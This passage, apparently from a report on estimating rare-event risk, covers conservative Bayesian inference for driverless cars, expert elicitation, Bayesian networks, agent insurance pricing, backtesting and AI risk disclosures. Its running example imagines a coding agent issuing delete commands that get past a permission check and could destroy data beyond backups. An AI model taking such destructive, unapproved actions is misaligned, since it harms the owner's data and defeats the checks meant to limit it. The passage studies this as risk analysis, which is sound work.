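A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few specialists can honestly provide that. When the record contains few failures or none, the result depends heavily on whatever they made up to fill the gaps. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of the 1993 work on why testing cannot confirm very low failure rates, asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars using two partial beliefs:

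- a confidence θ, held before road testing, that the car's death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε;
- a floor that no car's death rate can go below, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

Infinitely many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with these two statements. The method in effect updates each one with the record and gives the least favourable answer. A theorem identifies the worst case, so nobody has to try them all.

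In the published example, the developer's goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and θ is 90%. The claim to be tested is only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the car has driven n miles without a death, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate p. A much higher rate would be a less stubborn doubt, because a clean record would soon rule it out. The confidence in the claim is then

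θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

This approach reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million for Kalra and Paddock's test, which uses no prior belief. With a θ of only 10%, this approach takes 476 million miles.

Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior belief. Confidence was already 90% before the car drove anywhere, and a car slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. A 90% prior is a lot to assume about a learned driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults. An analyst who derived the 90% from the same road miles would be counting those miles twice.

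A death changes the worst case by moving the 90% to the floor, where the car is almost perfect. A death is almost impossible there, so it counts heavily against the favourable belief. By the paper's formula, the car would need about 1.6 billion miles with one death to reach 95% confidence, compared with 435 million under Kalra and Paddock's test. A strong prior belief therefore helps only while the record has no deaths.

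The same paper extends the method to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If assessors are 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because they were 90% confident that the old version met its engineering goal, but for the new version they have only their confidence that it is no worse than its predecessor. After a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, it would be hard to defend 99% confidence that a new version is no worse.

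Conservative assumptions also have to match the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that different predictions have different worst cases. Suppose the car in the example has driven 500 million miles without a death, and we want its expected death rate. Reusing the assumptions that are worst for the safety claim gives 1.1 deaths per 10 billion miles. The true worst case for the expected rate is about 1.9, because the record has nearly ruled out a rate as high as the human one but not a rate five times lower.

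A record that lacks detail can cause a similar error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened twice unnecessarily and twice failed to intervene when it should have. A less detailed log would show only the total of four failures, although a missed danger and an unnecessary stop can have very different consequences. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them conservatively.

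### Asking specialists

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names Cooke's method, SHELF and IDEA as suitable protocols. In Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser knows, and estimates from those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight.

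The method used to pool experts' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. If one expert puts a risk at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 1 billion, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20 million, while an average on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100 million. Neither method is wrong, so an analyst who publishes a pooled figure should publish the individual estimates too.

People who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce. Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered two substitutes, generalist forecasters with good track records and language models prompted to act as experts. It's unclear whether generalists can judge highly technical steps. Language models have produced estimates that correlate well with those of human experts, but these estimates could still be consistently too high or too low. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also somewhat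 circular, particularly if the model can infer what the estimate is for.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When somebody learns the state of one node, the calculation updates the probabilities of all the others, which an event tree with fixed probabilities does not do.

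In the coding agent's tree, the chance that the backup fails depends on whether the agent's credentials also open the backups. Suppose specialists think there is a 10% chance that they do. They judge that a restoration would then fail half the time, and otherwise one time in 100. The owner's record of restorations updates both the belief about the credentials and the forecast for the next restoration:

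| Restorations so far | Chance that the credentials open the backups | Chance that the next restoration fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.9% |
| One success | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Ten successes | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| One failure | 85% | 43% |

The restorations come from the incident record. The 10%, the one-half and the one in 100 are judgements, and so is the decision to draw an arrow from the credentials to the backup. (The owner could also just check the credentials, which would be quicker than waiting for a failure.)

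Jackson and colleagues' cyber-risk proposal, from January 2026, would use such networks to estimate whether AI has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level. Its case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. This is people misusing AI, not an agent failing by itself, but the sources of the inputs are similar:

- Historical records supply the volume of attacks. An industry group counted 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier.
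- Experiments supply some success rates. In one, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones.
- Specialists have to judge how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI, and how strongly one node affects another where nobody has measured it.

The proposal treats each expert estimate as if it came from a sample of companies, with a larger sample for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert estimates that 10% of companies have shared credentials, and this estimate is given the weight of 20 inspected companies. If inspections then find shared credentials at 9 of 30 companies, the updated estimate is (2 + 9) ÷ (20 + 30) = 22%. If an overconfident expert had claimed the weight of 1,000 companies, the estimate would still be about 11%, so analysts shouldn't accept an expert's confidence without testing it.

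Large networks also need more probabilities than anyone can supply. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Simplifying every node to success or failure reduces this number but leaves out partial successes. The inputs can also be biased, since security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. The proposal recommends combining several kinds of source and regularly reviewing the network's structure as well as its numbers.

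### Loss records as a scale for severity

Even without exposure data, an incident record can show how expensive failures get. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use loss records in this limited way in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* to work out how to insure AI agents. They want to price each task according to the customer, the assets at stake and the actions the agent takes.

There is no public history of insurance claims for AI agents, so one paper checked whether its assumed losses were of a plausible size by comparing them with 31 public loss events from related fields. The recorded losses range from $812, after an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, to $2.3 billion for a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. These amounts are not equally reliable, since the $2.3 billion is a company's projection rather than a settled loss.

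Xu and colleagues also checked their categories of loss against 10,037 incidents in the VERIS Community Database, and all but one fitted at least one category. About 93% involved exposed private data or secrets, but the database mainly collects data breaches, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of agent failures that will be leaks. The researchers use neither source to estimate how often agents cause losses.

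One of their examples shows how much the estimate depends on the missing frequency. A coding agent changes the records in a company's live database without a trial run, with $29,200 at stake. A formula that scores the agent's actions gives a 22.1% chance of failure, so the expected loss is $6,453. The scaling that turns the score into a probability is a default setting, meant to be recalibrated once data exist. If the true chance were a tenth as large, the expected loss would be $645, and the error could not be detected from past losses, however many were well documented.

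Their test results need the same caution. On simulated customers, their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the simulation also generated the "true" losses. On real agent logs, reviewers accepted 295 of 300 economic labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

### Backtesting

Comparing a risk model's forecasts with later incidents can improve the model as well as check it, if the events are frequent. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast how often human drivers would take over from the software. They compared several models' forecasts with the later takeovers, then used the past errors to recalibrate the models. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety,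 since fewer takeovers may just mean that drivers trust the car too much.

We learn little about the risk of a rare event by waiting to see whether it happens. If a company's annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, it has a 0.99^10 ≈ 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower risk by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 330 such years to reach 20 to 1.

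Thirty-three similar companies could supply 330 company-years of data in a decade, but the pooled data would be much less informative if all the companies ran agents built on the same language model, because their risks would not be independent.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop identified obstacles to checking risk models besides conflicting damage figures. The catastrophes that the models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts also need attacks carried out without AI as a baseline for measuring what AI adds, and these are becoming harder to find. The participants suggested testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much it helps them, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model.

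Sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time, shows which parts to test first. In the coding agent's tree, doubling the number of delete commands doubles the rate of permanent loss, while shared credentials would multiply it by fifty, so the backup is the better part to test first. The model can still be wrong after this analysis, but its owner will know which errors would matter most.

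When no test can establish the probability of a catastrophe, the decision need not depend on that probability alone. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. The coding agent's owner could, for example, forbid any agent from holding credentials that give access to the backups.

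### Did companies name the risks beforehand?

A backtest can also check whether a risk model included the right kinds of harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on the risk disclosures that US-listed companies must make to investors. They sorted 9,001 AI incidents and the AI risks in 18,229 company filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

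| Did the company's filings name that type of risk? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither | 950 (50.0%) |

Filings had named the risk type beforehand for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had named it for 93% of its incidents, mostly because it already warned about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, while Meta had named it for 41%.

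However, these figures are a poor measure of foresight. Companies have to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a company may foresee a harm to the public but leave it out because it expects no cost to itself. The filings also name risks without giving probabilities. The comparison doesn't penalise warnings about things that never happened, so a company that listed all 24 types would get a perfect score. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this could have happened because companies listed more risks, without understanding them any better.

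The study is more informative about whether companies revise their warnings after an incident. Of the 845 incidents whose risk type appeared in the company's filings both before and after the incident, 378 were followed by no change to the relevant passage. Only 23 led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved, and companies reported the incident itself in another 10 cases. Companies may update their internal risk models more often than their filings, but outsiders cannot check.

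### A form for reporting results

A single risk figure can hide whether it comes from a thousand failures or from one person's guess. A report should therefore label each quantity as observed, extrapolated or judged. Here is an example for the coding agent after a million tasks, with invented figures:

| Quantity | Kind | Estimate and range | Basis | Revise when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete commands | Observed | 100 per million tasks (81 to 122) | Owner's logs | The model or the mix of tasks changes |
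| Commands that get past the check | Observed | 10% (5% to 18%) | 10 of 100 commands | Permission rules change |
| Permanent losses so far | Observed | 0 (upper limit 3 per million tasks) | Owner's logs | Any loss occurs |
| Outage cost that one outage in 100 exceeds | Extrapolated | $46,000 ($9,000 to $3 million) | Pareto tail fitted to 10 outages | Another large outage occurs |
| Chance that the backup fails after the check has failed | Judged | 1 in 100 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10) | Specialists' estimates | Credentials or the backup system change |
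| Rate of permanent loss | Judged | 1 in 10 million tasks (1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million) | Product of the rates above | Any of its inputs changes |

The ranges for observed and extrapolated quantities are 95% intervals or limits. The range in the last row reflects only the specialists' disagreement about the backup, so the full uncertainty is larger.

A combined figure should take the label of its weakest input. The rate of permanent loss is therefore labelled "judged", even though two of its three inputs come from logs. By itself, the clean record shows only that the rate is below about 3 per million tasks. The estimate in the last row is 0.1 per million, and that thirtyfold difference depends on whether the specialists are right about the backup.

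The "Revise when" column follows a suggestion from Jackson and colleagues' workshop. Participants wanted modellers to track the assumptions behind each number, and generally preferred updating when new evidence appeared to updating on a fixed schedule. For quantities based on specialists' judgement, the basis should also include whether the specialists relied on a documented incident, a substitute such as labour costs, or only an imagined scenario. Xu and colleagues grade their own assumptions in a similar way.

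Below the table, the report should list the harms the model leaves out. For instance, the coding agent's tree doesn't cover leaked customer data, so its total is at best a lower bound on the harm the agent could do.
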